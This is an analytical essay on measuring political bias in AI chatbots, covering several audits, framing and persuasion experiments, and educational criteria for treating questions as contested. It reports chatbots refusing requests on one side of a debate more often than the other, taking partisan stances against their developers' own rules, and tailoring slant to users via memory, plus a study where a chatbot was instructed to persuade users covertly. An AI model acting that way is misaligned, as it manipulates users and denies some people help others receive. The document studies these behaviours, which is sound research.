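OpenAI applied the same method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Because most conversations aren't political, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in ten was biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

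### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) took its questions from Westwood, Hall and Grimmer's study of perceived slant but limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The table combines Schaul's figures for OpenAI with those in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

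| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | One answer | The rest |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

In many of the one-sided answers, the assistant openly took a side. OpenAI's model endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care, and it argued against the death penalty. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should not take a stance on moral questions like the death penalty. Arya, the assistant from the right-wing social media site Gab, also leaned left, although Gab advertises it as built on conservative principles.

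A 30-word answer can present both sides of a dispute. This one takes 27 words: "Supporters say that the worst murderers deserve to die and that executions deter others. Opponents say that executions are cruel and that courts sometimes condemn innocent people." Gemini usually gave a similarly balanced answer under the same limit. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more space for context. Results under the limit may show which side a model chooses when it has room for only one, but they can't show how often it would leave out a side in an answer of ordinary length.

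OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Schaul used the developer interface, which lacks ChatGPT's standing instructions, so users may well see more balanced answers than he did. Chance is a less likely explanation, because he asked each question five times and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers, but its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancel out. Mediaite ranks it with Gemini as "by far the most balanced", which confuses a balanced average with balanced answers. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, but it was too willing to treat at least one question as contested. It was the only model to offer an argument for conquest when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources.

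### Six models on 107 Swedish issues

Bruinsma and colleagues, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, used a much larger set of prompts before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 policy propositions from online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. Each combination had a neutral version, one calling the proposition a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, making 24,717 prompts for each of six models.

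Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into six categories: only for the proposition, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The researchers counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half its answers to the neutral version fell into one category.

| Model | Only for | Mostly for | Neutral | No clear tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
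| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

No model had a clear tendency against any of the 107 propositions, probably because the neutral prompts weren't very neutral. The researchers' example is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which requires the model to argue for the euro. The answers about gender also suggest that the models tended to support whatever the prompt proposed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions.

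Grok's answers fit a political explanation better. It scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and 1.92 on repealing the Act, taking the conservative side both times. It was also more favourable than the other models to deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and sending children to prison. Grok scored 1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03.

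GPT's 77 neutral results are harder to judge. Someone who asks for an argumentative essay and gets a balanced one hasn't received what they asked for. Phan and colleagues, who penalised verdict avoidance, would call many such answers unhelpful. GPT could evidently argue a side if the instruction was explicit enough. It supported the proposition 83% of the time when the prompt called it a good idea, and opposed it 98% of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea.

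Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that the models did not favour any party. The party comparison is weak evidence for this. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences in distance was statistically significant. The measure also codes each party's position on an issue as −2, −1, 1 or 2, and never as 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0 throughout, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's opinions, and it would come closest to the party with the mildest opinions, whatever their direction. A score near 0 can also mean that a model argued strongly for a proposal in half its texts and strongly against it in the other half, as Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge. They have not yet finished checking the automatic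 labels against human coders.

### Asking for each side in turn

Another kind of audit asks a model to help each side and compares the help. Amayuelas and colleagues, whose study of 16 languages also measured how neutral passages shift, applied a grading rubric that Anthropic published in 2025. A judge model reads two exchanges on the same topic. In one, the user wants text supporting a position, and in the other, text opposing it. The judge then chooses one of three verdicts:

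- The assistant was more willing to help the supporting side.
- It was more willing to help the opposing side.
- It treated the two requests alike, by helping with both or declining both.

The content may differ, but the judge has to consider quality, which means evidence and persuasiveness for arguments, and thoroughness, clarity and accuracy for explanations. Under two further prompts, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with the request and how much it hedged.

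This is close to Patten's neutrality of treatment. It also differs sharply from OpenAI's test, because an assistant that refuses both sides passes.

The judge compared answers to supporting and opposing requests in 12,318 pairs and found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Even-handedness was between 60% and 75% on gender, immigration and climate change, and above 82% on the other 11 topics. Uneven pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Answers to opposing requests also contained more hedging in all 16 languages, and the models refused opposing requests nearly three times as often as supporting ones.

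The wording of the requests may explain part of this. The gender topic was "gender equality", so an opposing prompt could ask for an editorial against gender equality policies. Many people object to particular gender policies, but few would say they oppose equality, so the supporting and opposing requests aren't equally easy to fulfil. In the Swedish study, models followed instructions to argue against a proposition more often than instructions to argue for one. Models therefore don't always favour the supporting side, and the result depends on how the researchers word the position.

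The share of uneven pairs also depends on the judge. Of the pairs that all three candidate judges graded, Gemini rated 85.9% even-handed and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2%. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and decided that Gemini's grade fit the rubric in 11. In some of these, the assistant had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. In others, it had written a balanced treatment instead of the requested argument. GPT-5.4-mini passed such answers because both users had received a substantial text. Under the rubric, writing an essay for a policy's supporters but a balanced description for its opponents counts as unequal treatment.

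The judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured, so these findings are more reliable than the 14.5% figure. However, no human raters have checked the grades yet.

### The language of the question

The report on Sweden used one language, and OpenAI's test used American English. Their results may not hold in other languages, because the neutral passages that Amayuelas and colleagues collected shifted with the language of the prompt. No language was consistently more favourable to one side. On public transport, the Portuguese and Chinese passages were far apart, in the same direction for all 11 models, but on most other topics the gap narrowed or reversed.

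The models also shifted in similar ways. The average pattern of ten models correlated at 0.61 with the eleventh's, so a user can't avoid the problem by switching to another company's assistant. The researchers looked for a cultural explanation by comparing the shifts with World Values Survey answers. They found no significant relationship on any of the 11 topics they could match, but with only 16 languages, they could easily have missed one.

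Translation could explain some of the effect of language, because every model received the same translated phrases. Changing the language moved the neutral position by 0.28 on the study's scale, more than replacing a word such as "about" with "regarding" within one language (0.16) or changing the model (0.09). Separating the effect of language from that of wording would require a second set of translations.

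### When ChatGPT remembers the user

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports an audit that, unlike those above, sent questions from real users' accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same kinds of question from each account, including where the candidates stood on an issue, how tariffs had affected the country and whom to vote for.

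ChatGPT received each question four times, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Its answers vary from run to run, so comparing the two answers without memory shows how much slant varies by chance. Phan and colleagues' test of covert bias had no such baseline. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory was on.

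Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. Democrats got slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones, although the researchers never told ChatGPT anyone's politics.

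The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources between answers with and without memory, so they think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. Some of the slant may come from making answers relevant to the user. If a user has often asked about hunting, an answer that says more about gun rights is more useful and also more slanted.

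The effect is small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. An audit that pooled all users could miss it completely, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. ChatGPT's memory seems to produce a weak form of what Fisher and colleagues called reflective neutrality, in which an assistant mirrors the user's bias.

### Slant from cited sources

An assistant can word a summary evenly and still take its facts from one side's website. This is a particular risk during elections. A model's training stops well before polling day, so anything current about a race has to come from web pages, as *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) explains. The paper traced what five models read about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok favoured the *New York Times* and Claude relied on Wikipedia. Claude's answers may therefore inherit Wikipedia's decisions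 about due weight, along with any mistakes in them.

Assistants also cite less well-known sources. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, an election website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. It quotes *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from established nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

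Sites that favour Democrats have used a similar method. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports on sites of unknown origin that target important House races. ChatGPT's answers drew on these sites, but Google's products avoided promoting them, so developers can evidently do something about the problem.

Naming the source doesn't help much here. "According to the Ballot Brief" is accurate, but a reader who has never heard of the site will probably take it for an ordinary voter guide. A grader who sees only the wording of the answer has no reason to mark it down. OpenAI left web search out of its bias test, so the test could not have detected this kind of slant.

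NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared AI answers with ordinary search results and found that both linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. The chatbots were also less likely than the search engines to leave a user with only false information. The company Forum AI found that four leading chatbots routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, but NPR's comparison suggests that this problem is not specific to chatbots. A single bad source is still harder to notice in an assistant's answer, because the assistant merges several sites into one text instead of showing them separately as a search engine does.

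The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked chatbots more than 3,100 questions and faulted 90% of their answers about elections. This figure combines factual errors, poor sources and bias, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots were biased. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

### One answer under several tests

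OpenAI's models took part in all the main audits, which makes it easier to see how much depends on the test.

| Audit | Request | What counts as neutral | Result for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Political questions, from calm to angry | None of five kinds of bias | GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than older models |
| Schaul | Policy questions, in 30 words | Positions from both sides | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning positions in 80% of answers |
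| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writing tasks on Swedish proposals | Descriptive or roughly balanced text | GPT Chat Latest was mostly neutral on 77 of 107 issues |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Separate requests for and against a position | Equal help for both, or none for either | GPT-5.4-mini was even-handed in 83.7% of pairs |
| CITP | Election questions from users' own accounts | Favouring neither party, whoever asks | ChatGPT moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side |

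Suppose an assistant answers "Should the death penalty be abolished?" with the attributed description, giving two arguments from supporters of the death penalty and two from opponents. This answer would pass the first three tests. If the user had instead asked for an editorial against the death penalty, the same description would count as declining the request under the paired rubric. The assistant would then fail if it wrote an editorial in favor of the death penalty for supporters who asked for one.

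Two equally good editorials, one for each side, would pass the paired rubric and OpenAI's test, which allows one-sided answers when the user asks for them. Schaul would have marked each editorial as one-sided. Two refusals would pass the paired rubric but fail OpenAI's test. None of these results is wrong, because the tests measure different things. Schaul's test measures whether an answer includes both sides, OpenAI's measures whether it serves the user, and the paired rubric measures whether the assistant serves different users equally.

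Audits using different methods have found that when models take a side on American policy questions, it is usually the left's. Schaul found this by marking positions, Forum AI found it for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Westwood, Hall and Grimmer found it by asking ordinary Americans. This pattern fits Stray and colleagues' finding that liberals approved of most default answers more than conservatives did. There is less reason to expect it in other countries, since the Swedish study found no clear preference for any party.

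Grok is consistently to the right of the other models, but whether it is right of centre depends on the test. Forum AI found that it leaned mainly right, while in Schaul's test it gave slightly more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. In the study of 16 languages, gender and immigration were among the topics with the least even-handed answers. They were also among the topics on which Grok differed most from the other models in Sweden.

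The evidence for Gemini's good reputation is mixed. Westwood, Hall and Grimmer's raters saw the least slant in Google's models, which also gave both sides most often in Schaul's test. Gemini 3 Flash was even-handed in 99.6% of paired requests. But in Swedish, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote neutral text less often than GPT did, and in Phan and colleagues' test of covert bias, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly better than GPT-5.5 for even-handed rhetoric.

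The percentages also go out of date quickly. OpenAI tested GPT-5 in October 2025, Schaul tested GPT-5.5 eight months later, and by the following October Convovo was testing GPT-6.1 Sol. A new model can raise or lower a company's score, so a user who wants to know whether today's ChatGPT is balanced can't rely on last year's figure.

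## Whether descriptive answers change readers' opinions

A writer who makes no judgment can still change readers' opinions. Experiments are needed to find out how much an assistant's descriptions do this, and psychologists were running relevant ones decades before chatbots existed.

### The same facts in different words

The best-known example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that will probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. They described the results to one group as lives saved and to another as deaths.

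| Wording | Certain result | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

The two rows describe the same programmes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Changing the wording moved the share who preferred the certain result by 50 percentage points. Psychologists call this a framing effect. It occurred even though both versions are descriptive and accurate.

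An assistant's answer about a real dispute will rarely have so large an effect, because participants had no prior opinion about the imaginary disease and each group saw only one wording. An assistant can write that 200 people will live and 400 will die.

### When readers meet both frames

Political frames usually stress different considerations rather than restate one number in two ways. In the death penalty debate, for example, one frame stresses justice for victims and another stresses the risk of executing an innocent person. A description of both sides includes both frames, which ought to help keep it from swaying readers.

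Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people in one survey whether a group with extreme views should be allowed to hold a rally. Some heard the question with a reminder of the importance of free speech, some with a reminder of the risk of violence, and some with both. The free speech reminder alone made people more likely to support allowing the rally, and the violence reminder alone made them less likely to. People who heard both tended to choose the answer that fitted their wider political values.

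An answer that describes both sides of a dispute may leave readers' opinions roughly unchanged, but this depends on which arguments the writer picks. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) had people rate how persuasive various frames were, then tested the frames in combination. On a proposal to limit urban growth, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour and economic cost a strong argument against. When two strong frames competed, their effects roughly cancelled. A strong frame influenced opinion more than a weak one, even if people met the weak one more often. Sometimes a weak frame pushed people further towards the other side.

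So two paragraphs of equal length can still move readers toward one side. If an assistant pairs the opponents' point about wrongful convictions with a weak argument for the death penalty, it may hurt the supporters' case more than leaving that case out would. OpenAI's instruction to give each side's strongest arguments matters more here than equal space. Even then, one side's best argument may persuade more people than the other's. In these experiments, "strong" meant only that people found a frame persuasive, and people can be persuaded by bad arguments.

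### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with AI assistants, run during the 2024 US presidential race while Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate. In it, 695 registered voters exchanged five messages about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after the conversation. A control group of 240 wrote down their own political thoughts instead of talking to a model.

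After the conversations, Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. That increase exaggerates the change in opinion, because anyone who moved from 50 points to 51 counted as a Biden voter. Biden's average share rose only from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the control group, the three models raised it by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, even with Trump's supporters. In a separate test of 18 models, Potter and colleagues found that the models refused to answer 36% of questions about the harm done by Biden's policies and 17% of the same questions about Trump's. The experiment therefore shows that slanted answers can sway voters without any instruction to persuade, but it provides little evidence about the effect of balanced ones.

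The study doesn't show that the slant caused the change, either. Among people who began undecided, those who got more pro-Biden answers moved further towards Biden. But Llama 3 had the strongest slant and the smallest effect compared with the control group, while GPT-4 had the weakest slant and the largest effect. These differences between models were well within the margin of error. Some Trump supporters moved towards Biden because an answer seemed fair to them. One praised the model's points about the economy and immigration under Biden and added that it "wasn't biased". Others disliked the slant so much that they ended up more firmly for Trump. An assistant that looks neutral may therefore have more influence than an obviously partisan one.

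### Accurate summaries with different emphasis

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing descriptive answers. Their 1,912 participants read summaries of two events in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries, all factually accurate, came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then gave their opinions on related matters, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

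| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

Nobody asked for a slant in the default version, but its readers still differed in their opinions from Wikipedia's readers by 0.1, about half as much as readers of the deliberately liberal version did. This gap is small, and Shu and colleagues could not detect it when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately.

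Wikipedia and the default GPT-4o are both meant to be neutral, but they can't both have been neutral in effect if their readers ended up with different opinions. The experiment can't show which one changed readers' opinions, because it had no group that read nothing. Shu and colleagues use Wikipedia as the baseline, but Greenstein and Zhu found that its articles on American politics are slanted.

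Search engines now put AI summaries above their results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 participants saw mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some participants saw no summary. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and those that stressed harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle.

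Xu and colleagues did not test a summary that gave both benefits and harms. The similar sizes of the two effects suggest that they might cancel out in a balanced summary. But only the summaries about harms clearly affected support for related policies. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, but if it is real, a summary that gives equal space to benefits and harms could still turn readers against a policy.

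### Eight weeks of covert argument

These studies measured opinions soon after a single text or conversation. Daniel Karell, senior author of the historical summaries study, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a similar possibility.

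The researchers built a chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group of 1,422, they instructed the chatbot to argue secretly against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the same chatbot without this instruction. At the end of the eight-week study, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

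| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month, towards the side argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create openings. Among people who did encounter it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues found that people whose conversations had more openings for the argument heard it more often but were no more persuaded, and the effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys. This is evidence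 against the idea that the effects of small nudges add up, at least for passing remarks.

The result is less reassuring about descriptive answers because the covert group had asked about something else, such as their finances, and got an aside about basic income. A person who asks an assistant whether to abolish the death penalty gets a full answer on that subject, and all of it can lean one way. This is closer to the openly persuasive conversation in how much attention the user gives the subject. A slightly slanted description is much less forceful than that conversation was, so its effect is probably well below 21 points, but it could be more than 1 point.

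A second experiment on the same platform is more informative because it directly compared a slanted answer with descriptive framing. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues assigned 4,423 users to one of two chatbot instructions, which applied whenever social media came up, and paid them to discuss the subject. Under the first instruction, the chatbot stressed the benefits of social media for mental health and did not volunteer any harms. Under the second, it gave both sides roughly equal weight and avoided a verdict.

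While the instructions were in force, users who got the slanted version were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than users who got the balanced one. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The slant was strong, since the chatbot was told to leave out one side, and subtler slants would presumably have less effect.

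The slanted version mainly changed beliefs about harm. Its users were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this gap was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks after the first survey. The chatbot had persuaded them partly by changing their beliefs about what experts think, as the paired comments did in Koehler's experiments on false balance. The balanced version could have misled people too, because the chatbot was instructed to call the research "genuinely mixed", a claim about the evidence that would be misleading if most of it pointed one way.

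This comparison had no group without either instruction, so it can't show whether the balanced answers changed anyone's mind. It was also a pilot that the researchers had not registered in advance.

### Whether a change of opinion is a failure

Suppose someone supports the death penalty only because they think it prevents murders. They read a fair description, learn that existing studies don't show whether it does, and become undecided. The assistant has helped them. Stray's reason for letting a fair answer change people's opinions applies here, since the assistant could have avoided changing this reader's opinion only by hiding the research.

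The average change in readers' opinions doesn't prove whether an answer was fair or slanted. Even a fair answer can shift the average, because its effect depends on what readers already knew. The average can also stay the same after a slanted answer if some readers can't move any further in the direction of the slant. Many of Biden's supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment had already given him all 100 points, so slant in his favour couldn't raise their scores. A slanted answer can also win over some readers and annoy as many others, leaving the average unchanged.

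When a descriptive answer changes a reader's opinion, it matters whether the reader was responding to a reason. The disease problem is a clear failure because "400 people will die" adds nothing to "200 people will be saved", so a reader who changes programmes is responding only to the wording. Learning that a court condemned an innocent man, however, is a reason to worry about executions. Selective use of facts falls in between, because the wrongful conviction is still a good reason, but if the assistant left out an equally relevant fact on the other side, the reader has given the conviction more weight than they would have if they had seen both.

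A small effect may matter more when an assistant reaches many people, and Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. This reasonable concern justifies checking an assistant's selection of facts very carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping relevant facts from voters.

### An experiment to separate slant from information

None of these experiments separates the effect of slant from the effect of information. A researcher studying opinions on the death penalty could separate them by having a supporter and an opponent agree on a list of relevant facts and arguments. Each would then write a description that included everything on the list, choosing their own wording and order. Participants would give their opinions, read one of the two versions or a text on an unrelated subject, and give their opinions again.

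Let S be the average support for the death penalty after reading the supporter's version, O the average after the opponent's version, and N the average after the unrelated text. Then:

effect of slant = S − O

effect of information = (S + O) / 2 − N

Suppose N is 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, S is 53 and O is 47. The differences in wording and order account for the 6-point gap between S and O, and the shared information lowers support by 5 points. Even the supporter's version reduces support for the death penalty. A researcher who tested only that version might think its wording was slanted against the death penalty, although the drop came from the facts it contained.

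The second formula is valid only if the two writers slanted their versions equally. Phan and colleagues' midpoint between two activists has the same weakness. Many pairs of writers would help, because one unusually skilled advocate would then affect the result less.

The researcher could add an assistant's ordinary answer, limited to the same list, and see whether its readers ended up nearer to S or to O. Another group could read a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side, like the one Stray and colleagues tested. Their participants approved of it almost equally, but nobody measured whether it changed their opinions. If it changed them mainly through its wording, equal approval would be weak evidence that its effects were neutral.

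To test the effect of selection, each writer could produce another version that omits a few items from the list. Participants would give their opinions, read the missing items, and answer again. If the difference between the two groups disappeared, the omissions would have caused it by keeping people uninformed, but if it remained, the first version would have shaped how people interpreted the items they read later.

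Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 1,570 readers per version, and detecting one of 0.034 takes about 13,600. Asking readers for their opinions beforehand considerably reduces the number needed, as it did for Velez and colleagues. The researcher should also ask again two months later, since the effect of slanted answers about social media had mostly faded by then.

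## Deciding which questions to treat as contested

If a child asks what shape the earth is, "Some people believe that the earth is round, and others believe that it is flat" is a bad answer. It attributes both views accurately but doesn't say which is right. The same kind of answer would be grotesque if the question were whether slavery was wrong, and dangerous if a parent asked whether vaccines cause autism. It would be a fair start if the question were whether to raise the minimum wage. On abortion, many people would want an assistant to describe the opposing views without judging between them.

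All five answers follow the same pattern, so an assistant can't determine from the pattern when to use it. Somebody has to decide beforehand that the shape of the earth is settled and that abortion is not. Wikipedia's editors base much of that decision on their sources, through due weight, but an AI developer has to find another way to make it.

Teachers face the same choice, and philosophers of education have argued about it for more than 50 years. They call teaching directive if the teacher tries to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and nondirective if the teacher only wants pupils to understand it. Descriptive framing is close to nondirective teaching.

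### Three tests developed for teachers

In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed the behavioural criterion, under which a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Bertucio (2016) objects in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* that this would make the Holocaust a fair subject for debate, because some people deny that it happened. In 2014, 8th-graders in California had an assignment on whether the Holocaust happened.

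In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed a stricter test, now known as the epistemic criterion. A question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". The test's best-known defender, the philosopher Michael Hand, sorts moral rules into three groups in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*. He argues that there is decisive reason to accept some, such as keeping promises, and that teachers should persuade pupils to accept them. There is decisive reason to reject others, such as bans on masturbation and homosexual acts. The arguments about the rest, such as not eating meat, are inconclusive, so teachers should only explain them.

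Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial if the state's public values, meaning its commitment to basic rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn the conduct at issue.

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the earth round? | Open, since some people say it is flat | Closed | No answer, since this isn't a moral question |
| Was slavery wrong? | Open if a few defenders are enough | Closed | Closed, since slavery violates basic liberties |
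| Do vaccines cause autism? | Open | Closed | No answer |
| Should the minimum wage go up? | Open | Open | Open |
| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Probably open | Disputed |

The behavioural criterion, which counts a question as contested if people disagree about it, is useless for an assistant because it leaves every question open. A developer could require a minimum number of dissenters, but that wouldn't separate the questions that the evidence has settled from those it hasn't. Many more people believe that vaccines cause autism than believe that the earth is flat, and the evidence is against both beliefs.

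The political criterion gives no clear answer on abortion because both sides appeal to basic rights. Many supporters of legal abortion say a woman's liberty includes the choice to end a pregnancy, and many opponents say a fetus has a right to life. Even the criterion's answer on slavery depends on which state's values count. American law protected slavery until 1865, so a teacher in 1850 could have used the criterion to condemn slavery only by appealing to values the state ought to have had.

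Hand's main objection to the political criterion concerns private conduct. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a student guide to one of Hand's articles, explains it with healthy eating. A liberal state shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools are right to encourage pupils to eat them. Coercion needs a much stronger justification than teaching, and Hand thinks defenders of the political criterion have confused the two. His objection also applies to AI assistants, which can't coerce anyone. An assistant should answer "yes" when a smoker asks whether to give up, even though basic liberties leave the choice to the smoker.

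All three tests apply to questions, and a single topic can contain several questions. Whether vaccines cause autism is closed under the epistemic criterion, but whether schools should require vaccination is open because it depends partly on how much liberty parents should have. A developer that classified the whole topic of vaccines as either contested or settled would misclassify one of these questions.

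Who disagrees also matters. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's summary, the philosopher Emily Robertson separates disputes among experts from disputes between experts and much of the public. The dispute over whether vaccines cause autism is of the second kind, so an assistant can report the experts' conclusion. Economists still argue about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates. Even if they settled that, people would disagree about how many lost jobs are acceptable.

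### Who decides what is reasonable

The epistemic criterion works well for the first four questions, but people also disagree about which views are contrary to reason. David Archard argued that sincere, careful people may never agree on whether a reason is good or bad. Hand replied that conscientious reasoners are not normally confused and have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds this hard to believe of abortion, euthanasia or torture, where people disagree about which reasons are good.

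Archard's point is less damaging to the criterion than it seems. If careful people can't agree on whether the reasons against abortion are good ones, their disagreement is evidence that the question is open, and the criterion classifies it as open. The more serious problem arises when one side thinks a question is closed and the other doesn't. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy found that several of the teachers they studied wanted to treat same-sex marriage as settled because they regarded opposition to it as morally equivalent to racism. Bertucio notes that opponents see declaring the question closed as another attack in the same conflict.

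Hand applied the test to three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that teachers should encourage pupils to believe that such acts are morally acceptable. Aldridge suggests that students look for a better argument against such acts in the work of the philosopher John Finnis. Hand may be right about all three arguments, but anyone who follows him is relying on a philosophical judgment that many thoughtful people reject. An assistant that followed him would give that judgment in every country where it operates.

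Dearden's definition of reason causes a further problem. He defined it as the "body of public knowledge, criteria of truth, critical standards and verification procedures" that people have developed by a given time. This fits science. People could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the moon, and on many points they no longer can. But in morals, the definition gives too much authority to whatever educated people currently think. If most educated people in a society defended slavery, slavery would count there as an open question, or even as one settled in its favour. Bertucio concludes that the epistemic criterion becomes the same as the behavioural one, and that the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, decide what is controversial.

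Hand avoids part of this objection by sorting moral rules according to the actual reasons for or against them. If there was decisive reason to reject slavery in 1800, then slavery was unjustified at the time, whatever people thought. This gets the history right but does little to help someone work out which of today's confident majorities is mistaken.

Dearden wrote that "serious and mature people can be in disagreement precisely over what is controversial", and asked whether power, a vote or a panel of experts should settle the matter. He didn't choose, and only remarked that, luckily, people mostly agree about which questions are controversial. That is truer of the minimum wage than of abortion, which some opponents consider as settled as whether murder is wrong, and some supporters as settled as whether slavery is wrong.

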